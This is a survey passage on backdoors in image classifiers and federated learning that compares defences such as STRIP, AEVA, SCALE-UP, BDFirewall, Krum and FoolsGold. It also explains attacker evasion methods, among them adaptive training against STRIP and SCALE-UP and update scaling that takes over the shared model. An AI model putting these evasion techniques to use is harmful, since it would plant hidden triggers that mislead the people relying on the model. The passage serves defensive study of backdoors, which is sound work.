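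| Dataset | STRIP, fixed triggers | STRIP, dynamic triggers | Clean images STRIP blocked | MISA, fixed triggers | MISA, dynamic triggers | Clean images MISA blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% | 89.9% | 1.8–2.2% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.9% | 88.2% | 0.6–2.0% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 21.2–27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 14.4–15.0% |
| GTSRB | 26.2% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 18.7–19.1% |

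The averages for fixed triggers have standard deviations of 24 to 37 percentage points, so STRIP caught almost everything in some networks and very little in others. Kiourti and colleagues plot cases in which the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap heavily. These triggers were near the main object, spread out, dynamic or made with a filter. In some traffic-sign networks with a trigger over the sign, triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones, whereas STRIP relies on them having lower entropy.

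The trigger's position matters because the second image usually has its main object in the middle too. In digit images, a square in the corner mostly overlaps empty background when STRIP blends the images, but a square in the centre overlaps the strokes of another digit. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) likewise reports that STRIP works for corner triggers and fails when the trigger overlaps the main content. Kiourti and colleagues also show a trigger vanishing where the second image is white, presumably because the added brightness reaches the maximum and the area is white with or without the trigger.

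The case against STRIP is weaker for dynamic triggers, since STRIP caught 88% to 97% of them on three of the four datasets. The comparison in the table also isn't fair, because MISA blocked far more clean images than STRIP on every dataset except MNIST. A site would soon switch off a detector that wrongly turned away one visitor in six. MISA also takes about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

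On traffic signs, STRIP was meant to block about 1% of clean images but blocked almost none. The threshold was therefore too low, probably because the entropies did not follow a normal distribution. A higher threshold would have caught more triggers, but Kiourti and colleagues tried the full range and found none that separated clean images well from those with triggers. Gao and colleagues had separated them perfectly on the same dataset, but they tested only one trigger on one network, while Kiourti and colleagues tested 144 networks.

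Facial expressions and filters are even harder for STRIP to detect. In the *FaceHack* experiments, Sarkar and colleagues set STRIP to block 1% of clean images, and it caught none of the images with FaceApp filters. Its best result was three of ten test images, for a slightly open mouth. These failures make sense, because a smile is no longer clear once STRIP blends it with another person's face. However, the filter backdoors also worked on only one source class, and STRIP has trouble detecting such backdoors whatever the trigger looks like.

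### Backdoors that depend on the original image

A source-specific backdoor activates only when the trigger appears on an image from the right class. Blending keeps part of the trigger but mixes the original object with another, so the model often no longer recognises the right class and its prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for a clean image. When Gao and colleagues tried STRIP on their backdoor with seven source classes, the entropy distributions of clean and triggered images differed, but a defender would have needed triggered images to use the difference. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against such backdoors.

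In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can plant a source-specific backdoor using poisoned data alone. They stamped the trigger on images of traffic signs from one source class and gave them the target label. They also stamped it on "cover" images from other classes but kept the correct labels, so that the network learned to ignore the trigger on those classes. In one test, mislabelled images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%. The backdoor worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of the others.

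STRIP could still detect the backdoor when it blends the input with another image from the source class. If it blends the input with 100 random images and all classes are equally common, about ten of those images would come from the source class on CIFAR-10, but only two or three on traffic signs, which have 43 classes. In the results of Tang and colleagues, the two groups of entropies were indeed easier to tell apart on CIFAR-10.

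The researchers then let STRIP blend inputs only with images from the source class, an advantage no real defender would have. It still had to block 54.2% of clean signs to catch 95% of triggered ones. SentiNet also failed, even when they gave it the exact trigger to cut out, because pasting the trigger onto signs from other classes did not activate the backdoor.

### Training the network to look unsure

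An attacker who knows that the defender uses STRIP can train against it. Gao and colleagues tried this themselves on CIFAR-10. They stamped 600 training images with the trigger and labelled them with the target class. They also blended each stamped image with ten clean ones, gave every blend a random label and added the blends to the training set. The network learned to predict the target class for stamped images but to make uncertain predictions once those images were blended. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, and the entropies STRIP measures for clean and triggered images became similar.

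Gao and colleagues reply that the defender can detect the manipulation from clean images alone. The entropy of clean images no longer followed a normal distribution and was always above 3.0 bits, compared with an average of 1.11 for an ordinary backdoored network with the same trigger. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32, so the network's predictions on any blended image were close to random. They saw the same abnormal pattern on traffic signs.

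The reply works against this attack, but mainly because the random labels were crude. An attacker could instead label each blend with the true class of one of the two pictures in it. The network might then split its probability between two classes, giving an entropy near 1 bit, which is what a defender expects from clean images. Gao and colleagues did not test this version. *TED++* (2025) describes STRIP as vulnerable to attacks built against this kind of test. The manipulation only requires adding images to the training set, so an attacker who supplies data could attempt it without controlling the training.

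## Defending a model that can only be queried

STRIP doesn't need a model's weights, but it needs the probability the model gives to each class. Some machine-learning services don't give customers all of these probabilities. Since 2021, researchers have built defences for customers who see only probabilities, customers who see only a label, and customers who can't afford extra queries.

### What a customer gets back

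A customer of machine learning as a service (MLaaS) has white-box access if the company trains a model and hands over the weights, but not if it keeps the model and sells predictions. *DeBackdoor* considers a case in between, where a developer receives the model as a program whose weights they can't read. The developer can run the program as often as their hardware allows, whereas a customer of a hosted model may pay for every query.

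Prediction interfaces also differ in what they return. Li and colleagues write that MLaaS customers see only predictions, and name Google's and Microsoft's platforms as examples, but the sources they cite are general product pages. Amazon's and Google's image-labelling services have returned a confidence score with each label they list, which is more than a label alone but less than a probability for every class. A short list can stall a search for a trigger, because if the suspected target class isn't on it, the defender can't tell whether a change to the image raised that class's probability from 0.1% to 1%.

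Papers use the term "black-box" inconsistently, so it doesn't reliably indicate what access a defence needs. Gao and colleagues list *Neural Cleanse* as black-box in their comparison with STRIP, although it computes gradients through the network. Guo and colleagues point out in the *AEVA* paper that DeepInspect, a detector with "black-box" in its title, uses the model's parameters to train a trigger generator. Li and colleagues put STRIP among the white-box methods, but it reads only the output probabilities, so *DeBackdoor* is right to count it as black-box.

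Another weakness of any check on a hosted model is that it covers only the model that answered the queries. A dishonest provider could switch models afterwards, or recognise a long run of nearly identical images as a test and answer them with a clean model. A developer with a sealed program at least knows that the program they tested is the one they will use.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

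B3D (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the objective and outlier test of *Neural Cleanse* and changes only how it searches for a trigger. It uses natural evolution strategies, which need the value of the loss but not its gradient.

The search maintains a probability distribution p over possible triggers. At each step it draws n candidates z₁ to zₙ, stamps each one on the clean images and computes the loss L from the probabilities the model returns. It then shifts the distribution towards the candidates with a low loss, using the estimate

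gradient ≈ (1/n) Σₖ L(zₖ)·∇ log p(zₖ)

The defender chose p and can differentiate it, so they don't need the model's gradient. However, the method needs many queries. Testing 20 candidates on 50 images would take 1,000 predictions for a single step, and the search takes many steps for each class.

B3D searches for the same kind of trigger as *Neural Cleanse*, so it makes the same assumptions about the trigger. *DeBackdoor* reports that, in tests on WaNet's warping trigger, B3D did better than guessing only on handwritten digits, the simplest of the three datasets.

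### Detecting a backdoor from labels alone

B3D can distinguish a slightly better trigger from a slightly worse one because the model's output probabilities differ between them. If the model returned only labels, a search for one shared trigger would need every image with the trigger added to be near the boundary between two classes, which is hard to arrange.

AEVA therefore treats each image separately. It looks for a small change μ that moves the image into the suspected class when added to it, and then examines how the change is spread over the pixels. For one image x and one suspected class, the procedure is roughly this:

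1. Blend x with a clean image of the suspected class, and adjust the proportions until the blend sits on the boundary between the classes.
2. Add 200 small random changes u₁ to u₂₀₀ to the blend, one at a time. Record S = 1 if the model returns the suspected class and S = −1 if it doesn't.
3. Average the products: g = (1/200) Σₖ Sₖ·uₖ. This approximates the direction in which the suspected class becomes more likely.
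4. Use g to improve the change, and repeat until a small change is enough.
5. Scale the change so that its absolute values add up to 1, and record the largest one, called the peak.

In a backdoored network, the change tends to concentrate on the trigger's pixels, producing a high peak, because altering a few of them is the easiest way to move an image into the target class. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for two simplified models, in the limit of infinitely many poisoned images. They also prove that the loss *Neural Cleanse* minimises can't exceed the loss for an added change μ by more than a constant times the number of pixels μ alters. But that proof concerns one μ shared by all images, while the procedure finds a different one for each, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

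One image isn't enough to tell an infected class from a clean one. In a test on CIFAR-10, about 47% of the peaks for infected classes fell within the range for clean ones. If the images were independent, the chance of six peaks all falling in that range would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA scores a suspected class by taking the highest peak among 40 images from each of the other classes and adding these maxima. It then applies the outlier test from *Neural Cleanse* to the scores, with a threshold of 4 instead of 2. Guo and colleagues chose this threshold using a separate set of infected and clean models, which the defender they describe would not have.

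The AEVA evaluation used 240 infected and 240 clean networks for each of three datasets. An infected network counted as detected only if AEVA flagged the right class and no other.

| Dataset | Classes | Infected networks detected | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 96.7% | 99.2% |

*Neural Cleanse* did only slightly better than AEVA, despite having full access to the weights. With an opaque 4 by 4 square as the trigger on CIFAR-10, it classified 95.0% of the networks correctly, compared with 91.5% for AEVA.

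The number of queries would deter most customers. On CIFAR-10 there are ten suspected classes, nine other classes for each and 40 images per class, so estimating g once for every image takes 10 × 9 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 predictions. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, it takes about 318 million. At $1 per thousand predictions, that would cost $720 for CIFAR-10 and $318,400 for Tiny ImageNet, and the search needs more than one estimate per image. A defender would need far fewer predictions with fewer source classes. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA still caught most backdoors with images from only eight classes, which would cut the number of predictions to about 13 million.

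AEVA also needs the trigger to be small, though its pixels can be scattered. It identified all ten CIFAR-10 networks with scattered triggers. On the 64 by 64 images of Tiny ImageNet, accuracy stayed at 71.7% or more for squares smaller than 14 by 14 pixels (under 5% of the image), and AEVA failed on larger ones. Several triggers for the same class also weakened it, because the change could concentrate on any of them. Accuracy was 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three. Adding up the five largest values instead of taking the peak raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%.

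Guo and colleagues have some evidence that faint overlays make a network too sensitive to random noise. They trained networks with an overlay covering the whole image at 90% transparency, then added noise of at most 0.025 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The noise changed the predicted label of 67.8% of ordinary images, compared with 0.2% for clean networks. A customer could run this test with only two queries per image. It worked much less well when the overlay covered only a quarter of the image, with 6.42% of labels changing. An attacker could probably also remove the sensitivity by training on clean images with added noise and their correct labels, much as Nguyen and Tran did with altered warps.

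### Searching from a list of trigger types

DeBackdoor lets the defender choose the kinds of trigger to look for. The defender writes a template for each kind, such as a patch with an unknown position, size and pattern, or a warp with an unknown grid of displacements. The method then searches each template for settings that make the model assign images to a suspected class.

It would be natural to score a candidate by its attack success rate, but that number moves only when a label changes. DeBackdoor uses a smooth substitute. For each triggered image, let d be the probability of the suspected class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average over the images of

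1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

When λ is very large, each image scores 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the ordinary success rate. A moderate λ also rewards partial progress. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the suspected class's probability from 10% to 30% while another class stays at 60%. The predicted label stays the same, but with λ = 10 the image's score rises from 0.007 to 0.047.

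The search uses simulated annealing. At each step it changes the trigger at random and keeps the new version if the score improves. Early on it sometimes keeps a worse version, which helps it escape a local optimum. *DeBackdoor* cites proofs that such a search eventually reaches the best solution, but the classic proofs require the probability of accepting a worse version to fall extremely slowly. Here it falls much faster, so the experiments are better evidence that the search works. The number of predictions is roughly the product of the number of classes, the number of steps and the number of images scored at each step.

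*DeBackdoor* gives its results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, DeBackdoor scored 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets. For patch triggers, it scored 1.0 on three datasets and 0.9 on the fourth, handwritten digits. Some patches on the digit images covered 10 by 10 pixels out of 28 by 28, enough to make one digit look like another, so the search also found working "triggers" in clean networks. DeBackdoor also scored 1.0 on WaNet and on LIRA, which adds faint noise that varies from image to image.

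An AUROC of 1.0 means only that some threshold would have separated backdoored from clean networks perfectly, but a defender has to choose the threshold in advance. *DeBackdoor* uses a standard threshold of 95%. For LIRA backdoors with a single target class, the recovered triggers scored 75.0% on average on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on traffic signs, while those for clean networks scored 15.8% and 10.2%. The 95% threshold would therefore miss many LIRA backdoors that a 50% threshold would catch.

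The defender must also have the right template. For WaNet, the search used the attack's own formula and tried grid sizes from the original WaNet paper. An attacker who invents a new kind of change escapes detection unless the network has also learned to respond to a change that one of the defender's templates covers. For example, DeBackdoor caught LIRA with a template for fixed noise because the LIRA networks had also learned to respond to a fixed pattern.

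### A test that doesn't look for the trigger

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces BProm, which tests a suspect model on an unrelated classification task without describing the trigger. BProm shrinks pictures from another dataset, surrounds each with a frame of adjustable noise, and tunes the frame until the model classifies the pictures as accurately as it can. In a backdoored model, the target class borders every other class, so Huang and colleagues expect such a model to perform poorly on the new task.

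Low accuracy could have other causes, so BProm learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using about 20 small models that the defender trains, half of them with a backdoor. This took 4.8 hours for one common network design. The defender needs probabilities from the suspect model and some clean images of the kind it was trained on. Tuning the frame also takes many queries, because the defender can't use gradients and has to test candidate frames on the suspect model.

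With clean images equal to 10% of the test set, BProm's average AUROC over eight attacks was 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on traffic signs. The attacks included warps, blended triggers and triggers that change from one image to the next, although the defender's own backdoored models contained only simple patches. These scores come from 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, and detection was weaker in some of the paper's other tests. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, the AUROC was 1.000 when 20% of the training data was poisoned but 0.607 when 5% was. Huang and colleagues describe detection as stable, which is hard to reconcile with this difference. For WaNet on traffic signs, replacing the unrelated dataset with house numbers reduced the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.500.

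BProm assumes very little about what a trigger looks like, but it does assume that the backdoor makes the model assign triggered images from all other classes to a single class. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with all-to-all backdoors.

### Brightening the image

Checking a model before use doesn't help a customer who has to use it anyway. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) screens each incoming image with a handful of queries and needs only the model's predicted labels. It multiplies every pixel's brightness by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping values at the maximum, and has the model classify the five copies. It blocks the image if the share of copies that keep the original label is above a threshold.

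A pixel of brightness 60 becomes 180 in the first copy and reaches the maximum of 255 in the others. Most of an ordinary picture washes out, and the model changes its answer. A black-and-white trigger is unchanged, because black stays at 0 and white at 255. Guo and colleagues found that backdoored models also kept their answer for subtler triggers. Their proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes that the training set contains as many poisoned images as clean ones, far more than most attackers would use.

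Here AUROC measures how well a defence separates triggered images from clean ones, rather than backdoored models from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on five of six attacks, including WaNet and the hidden-text noise of Li, Li and colleagues. STRIP did no better than chance on those two. Patch size hardly mattered on Tiny ImageNet, where SCALE-UP scored above 0.93 at every size tested. SCALE-UP did worst on a trigger made of faint noise over the whole image, designed to push any picture towards the target class. It scored 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Tiny ImageNet. Brightening the image probably erases much of this noise, because the noise disappears wherever a pixel reaches its maximum value.

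When Huang and colleagues ran SCALE-UP on Tiny ImageNet, it detected warps perfectly but scored 0.515, close to guessing, on both the Trojan Attack and an adaptive version of the blended overlay. In the adaptive version, the attacker gives some triggered training images their correct labels, so that the network learns a weaker link between the overlay and the attacker's label. Their scores for a plain patch were also lower than the original ones, at 0.74 compared with 0.94 to 0.95 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.79 compared with 0.97 on CIFAR-10. They poisoned only 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but Guo and colleagues report more than 0.95 on successful attacks at 0.4%, so the low poisoning rate doesn't obviously explain the difference.

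Huang and colleagues also object that SCALE-UP's AUROC is only 0.42 to 0.51 on clean models. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a trigger does nothing to a clean model. No detector could identify triggered images by their effect, and letting them through would do no harm. A customer with a clean model needs to know how many ordinary images the filter blocks, which AUROC doesn't measure.

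False alarms could be a serious problem for images such as scanned text and handwritten digits. These consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, so brightening barely changes them, and clean images would probably keep their labels as reliably as triggered ones. Guo and colleagues tested only photographs, and found that those in some classes keep their labels more often than those in others. Correcting for this with 100 clean images per class raised the average score on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.933.

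An attacker who knows about the test can defeat it. Guo and colleagues trained a network on brightened triggered images with their correct labels, and SCALE-UP's score fell to 0.467. A little random noise was then enough to disable the backdoor. They conclude that a defender could add noise, but the defender would have to add it to every image and would lose some accuracy. The attack only requires adding more labelled images to the training set, so someone who only supplies data could attempt it.

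SCALE-UP slowed predictions by about 5% on the defender's own hardware, because the model could process the copies of each input together. But a customer who pays per prediction would pay for six predictions per input instead of one.

### Cleaning an image without consulting the model

Li and colleagues consider a customer who won't pay for any extra queries. Their defence, BDFirewall, alters every image before the customer submits it, in the hope of removing any trigger, and never queries the model to check whether this worked. ZIP and SampDetox, two earlier methods with the same aim, rely on diffusion models to repair the image afterwards.

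ZIP removes an image's colour and blurs the image to destroy any trigger, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild the picture. It treats every image the same way. The blur removes fine detail from the picture itself but leaves a large logo or a wave across the whole image. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced average accuracy on clean images from 92% to 77%.

SampDetox applies light noise to the whole image and heavy noise to areas it flags as possible visible triggers. It assumes that a trigger which barely alters an image's overall structure is easy to destroy. A small opaque patch violates this assumption because it changes very little of the image but survives unless heavy noise covers it. SampDetox also often puts the heavy noise in the wrong place, which damages the image and leaves the trigger working.

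BDFirewall instead sorts triggers by what they do to the pixels they touch, and has a separate stage for each class of trigger:

1. *High-visibility triggers* replace pixels outright, as a sticker does. One network marks the parts of the image that look out of place, and another fills them in from their surroundings. Li and colleagues trained both on clean pictures to which they had added random squares, circles and triangles.
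2. *Semi-visibility triggers* are overlays mixed into the whole image. A third network learns to treat the ordinary picture as the noise and recover the overlay beneath it. BDFirewall then subtracts the recovered overlay from the image. The training overlays had mask values between 0.1 and 0.4, which is 60% to 90% transparency.
3. *Low-visibility triggers* are nearly imperceptible changes such as warps and hidden noise. They tend to be fragile, so BDFirewall adds light noise to break them and removes it again with a diffusion model.

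The order of the stages matters because the noise in the third stage blurs the edges that the first stage detects. When Li and colleagues ran the noise stage before the patch stage, the attack success rate for a small patch rose from 2.4% to between 25% and 33%. Each stage is also necessary. Without the second stage, a sine-wave trigger still worked 98.9% of the time.

### Eleven attacks

The table shows how often each trigger still worked on CIFAR-10 after cleaning.

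| Trigger | Class | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox | BDFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small grid) | High | 95.0% | 81.1% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Input-aware patch | High | 98.3% | 14.1% | 49.5% | 3.5% |
| TrojanNN (apple logo) | High | 100% | 88.7% | 73.0% | 2.3% |
| Label-consistent (four grids) | High | 100% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 1.4% |
| Blended (Hello Kitty) | Semi | 99.9% | 29.3% | 54.3% | 4.0% |
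| LF (smooth overlay) | Semi | 99.3% | 77.9% | 44.2% | 4.4% |
| SIG (sine wave) | Semi | 99.9% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| ISSBA (hidden text) | Low | 100% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| BPP (reduced colours) | Low | 99.8% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| WaNet (warp) | Low | 89.7% | 32.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| WaveAttack (wavelet change) | Low | 90.8% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, Li and colleagues report that the attack success rate is 33.25 percentage points lower on average with BDFirewall than with the leading earlier defences. They report a gap of 56.71 points for CIFAR-10 alone, but their detailed results show about 30. Almost all of the gain comes from patch and overlay triggers. For the four low-visibility triggers on CIFAR-10, BDFirewall and SampDetox are within half a point of each other, as expected, since BDFirewall's third stage takes its method from SampDetox.

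BDFirewall's headline speed gain of 111 times applies to batches of 128 images. For a single image, it took 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.40 for SampDetox and 7.49 for ZIP, which makes it about three times as fast as SampDetox. BDFirewall's first two stages need a single pass each, and the third uses 20 diffusion steps, compared with 140 in SampDetox and 1,000 in ZIP. Cleaning an image still takes about 30 times as long as classifying it.

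The defence cleans every image, including those sent to a clean model, and this lowers accuracy. With cleaning networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself, average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.0% to 87.7%, which raises the number of errors by about half. A real customer may not have pictures that match the provider's training data so closely. When Li and colleagues trained the cleaning networks on CIFAR-100 instead, average accuracy fell to 82.4%, with more than twice as many errors as without the defence. The average attack success rate rose by only 1.14 points, although for the sine wave it went from 2.0% to 8.4%. CIFAR-100 is also a collection of small everyday photographs, so a customer with less similar pictures could do worse.

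BDFirewall failed against a backdoor triggered by the green colour of a car, which doesn't look out of place in the picture. Li and colleagues argue that such attacks matter little because they work only on certain objects. The triggers in *FaceHack* suggest otherwise, because they are smiles and raised eyebrows, which also look natural and which an attacker can produce at will on almost any face. BDFirewall has not been tested on those triggers. Li and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows the three trigger classes and designs a trigger to fall between them. One example would be a patch with a mask value of 0.6, fainter than the stickers in the first stage and stronger than the overlays in the second.

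### Paying for lost access

These defences show that losing access does not always force a defender to assume more about the trigger.

| Defence | What it reads | Predictions needed | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probabilities | Many for each class | One small trigger for all images, few infected classes |
| AEVA | Labels | At least 720,000 for ten classes | A small trigger, few infected classes |
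| DeBackdoor | Probabilities | Many for each class | The network responds to a trigger type on the defender's list |
| BProm | Probabilities | Many for each model | One class attracts images from all the others |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | Five extra for each image | The trigger still works when brightened |
| BDFirewall | Nothing | None | The trigger resembles a patch, an overlay or fragile noise |

B3D and AEVA make roughly the same assumptions about triggers as *Neural Cleanse*, but they use queries in place of gradients. AEVA came within a few points of *Neural Cleanse*'s accuracy. If the trigger is small, a defender who can only query the model but has a few days of computing time therefore loses little compared with one who has the weights. BProm assumes less than *Neural Cleanse* about what a trigger looks like, but it needs extra models and data.

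Defences need stronger assumptions when they can make only a few queries. SCALE-UP can observe the model's reaction only five times, so it has to assume that a trigger will cause one particular reaction. A defence that can query the model can recognise a trigger by its effect, whatever the trigger looks like. BDFirewall can't query the model at all, so it has to identify what doesn't belong in an image from the image alone.

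## Federated learning, where the server may not see the updates

A federated-learning server could run white-box tests on the shared model, but it has none of the clients' data and may not see their individual updates. Most federated defences therefore rely far more on assumptions about the clients than on assumptions about the trigger.

### One round of training, and how a client takes it over

In each round, the server sends the current weights w to some of the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update u, the difference between its new weights and w. The server then averages the updates from the s clients that took part:

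new w = w + (1/s) Σ uᵢ

A malicious client can poison its training data with trigger-stamped images, but updates from honest clients dilute its contribution. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a backdoor planted this way soon disappears from the shared model. In the paper's stronger attack, the client scales up its update before sending it.

Suppose one weight of the model is 2.00 and the attacker wants it to be 3.00. Ten clients take part, and the nine honest ones each send +0.01 because training has nearly finished. If the malicious client sends +1.00, the average is (9 × 0.01 + 1.00)/10 = 0.109, and the weight moves only to 2.109. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends +10.00, the average is 1.009 and the weight moves to 3.009. By doing the same for every weight, the attacker replaces the shared model with its own in one round. An attacker who doesn't know the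 right multiplier can raise it a little each round and check how well the backdoor works.

Some servers give more weight to clients that report more training data, so a client can gain the same influence by lying about how much it has. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated attacks and defences, weights all clients equally.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

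Secure aggregation hides individual updates because they can reveal something about a client's data. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

For example, suppose three clients have updates of 7, 12 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around after 99. Clients 1 and 2 share the secret 61, clients 1 and 3 share 30, and clients 2 and 3 share 88.

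- Client 1 sends 7 + 61 + 30 = 98.
- Client 2 sends 12 − 61 + 88 = 39.
- Client 3 sends 5 − 30 − 88 = −113, which wraps around to 87.

The server adds the masked values 98, 39 and 87 to get 224, which wraps around to 24, the sum of the true updates 7, 12 and 5. Each message on its own looks like a random number. Real updates are long lists of decimals, so clients first convert them to integers. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) reports that a practical version needs less than twice the usual communication, even if a third of the devices drop out partway through.

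If client 1 drops out, the other two messages add up to 26 instead of 17, because the secrets 61 and 30 no longer cancel. The clients therefore give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the server reconstruct a missing client's secrets. But if client 1 was only slow and its message of 98 arrives later, the server can subtract 61 and 30 and read the update, 7. To prevent this, each client also adds a private random number to its message. For any one client, the others will help the server recover either the shared secrets or the private number, but never both.

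### Defences that don't need individual updates

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only masked updates, so it can't tell whether one client sent an update a thousand times larger than the rest. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to detect backdoors in this setting, points out that the encryption lets an attacker submit any parameters. Defences that measure the distance between updates, compare their directions or discard outliers can't run on masked updates without a redesigned protocol.

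A server can still limit the size (norm) of each update when it cannot see the updates. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Hammer and Anvil* that a client can show its update is below an agreed size with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Dao and colleagues' tests, a single round of scaled-up updates gave the backdoor a 99.4% success rate on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging and 0.0% when the server limited their size. Against attackers who sent updates of ordinary size over many rounds, the limit reduced the success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

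A server could also ask for the sum of the updates from each of several small groups of clients and compare the groups. Median of means, one of the defences that Fenaux and colleagues tested, averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of the group averages for each weight, so in principle it needs only the group sums. Repeating this with new groups makes the estimate steadier, but the overlapping sums could let the server work out individual updates.

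*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not require the server to judge individual updates, so it should be compatible with secure aggregation. Before each round, the server trains the shared model on unrelated public images. This activates neurons that backdoors tend to use but the main task rarely does, so that honest clients' updates counteract the backdoor when the server averages them. The server needs a supply of suitable images.

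### A limit on the number of attackers

If the server can see individual updates, it can choose among them. Krum, from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), doesn't average the updates. It selects the one closest to its neighbours and uses that for the whole round. With n clients, of which at most m are malicious, the score of update i is

Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ|², over the n − m − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

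and the lowest score wins. Suppose five clients send the single numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9.0, and m is 1, so that each score counts two neighbours. The update of 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and wins, while 9.0 scores more than 118. But if the malicious client sends 1.15 instead of 9.0, it scores 0.005 and wins. The server then adopts its update undiluted. An update has millions of weights, so it can be close to the others overall and still carry a backdoor.

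Krum requires more than 2m + 2 clients to tolerate m attackers, so it allows at most eight attackers among 20 clients. With eight attackers, each update's score uses its ten nearest neighbours, at least two of which must be honest. With nine, the score uses nine neighbours, and all the neighbours of an honest update could be malicious.

The proof also needs honest updates to be very similar. Write V for the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the true gradient g. The condition, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives it, is

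2·(n − m + [m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)] / (n − 2m − 2))·V < |g|²

For 20 clients and eight attackers, the factor in front of V is 808, so an honest gradient's typical error must be less than about 1/28 of the true gradient's length. Even with one attacker, it must be less than about 1/6.5. Clients can reduce the error by computing each gradient from more images, but this doesn't remove the differences between clients' data. The true gradient also shrinks as training converges, which makes the condition harder to meet just when the scaling attack works best. The proof only limits how far the chosen update lies from the true gradient on average, and doesn't cover backdoors.

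### Clients whose data differ

Client data is called non-IID when its distribution differs between clients. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) lists four kinds of difference: clients may hold different classes, different-looking examples of the same class, data of different quality, or different amounts of data. An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, which a filter can mistake for an attack.

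Experiments usually create the difference artificially by dividing each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Lower values of the distribution's parameter α make the shares more uneven, and most of the tests below use 0.5.

AlignIns, a defence from 2025, shows what can go wrong. It checks whether each update points in roughly the same direction as the shared model and whether the signs of its largest entries match those in most other clients' updates, then discards outliers. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested AlignIns and several other defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and averaged the results over three attacks.

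| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, skewed data | Clean accuracy, even data | Clean accuracy, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.72% | 81.91% | 92.16% | 90.05% |
| AlignIns | 0.26% | 60.67% | 90.97% | 87.59% |
| FoolsGold | 0.46% | 25.87% | 91.02% | 86.34% |
| FLAME | 0.71% | 1.79% | 88.59% | 83.30% |
| Snowball | 0.55% | 5.08% | 87.14% | 54.86% |
| FedSurrogate | 0.37% | 1.77% | 91.22% | 87.65% |

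All five defences work when data is spread evenly across clients. When it is skewed, AlignIns and FoolsGold let attacks through, while FLAME and Snowball block most of them but reject many honest clients in doing so. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, limits the length of the rest and adds noise. It rejected about 32% of honest clients. Snowball rejected almost 88%, which explains its poor accuracy.

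Skewed data doesn't always weaken a defence. On CIFAR-100, AlignIns kept the average attack success rate at 0.18% with equally skewed data. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates varied so much that the malicious ones, which resembled each other, stood out. If so, the result depended on the malicious updates being similar.

### Attackers who look alike

FoolsGold is designed to stop an adversary who controls many clients and gives them all the same hidden task. It explicitly assumes that these clients' updates will point in similar directions, while honest clients' updates will differ more because their data differ. FoolsGold measures the cosine similarity between updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It then gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble those of other clients.

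In the table, skewed data hurt FoolsGold, although by this reasoning they should help it by making honest clients more diverse. Abacha and colleagues explain that honest updates can also align when data are skewed, as might happen if two clients hold mostly pictures of the same few classes. Dao and colleagues found that, with no attacker present, a model trained on handwritten characters divided by writer reached 10.2% accuracy with FoolsGold, compared with 74.8% with plain averaging.

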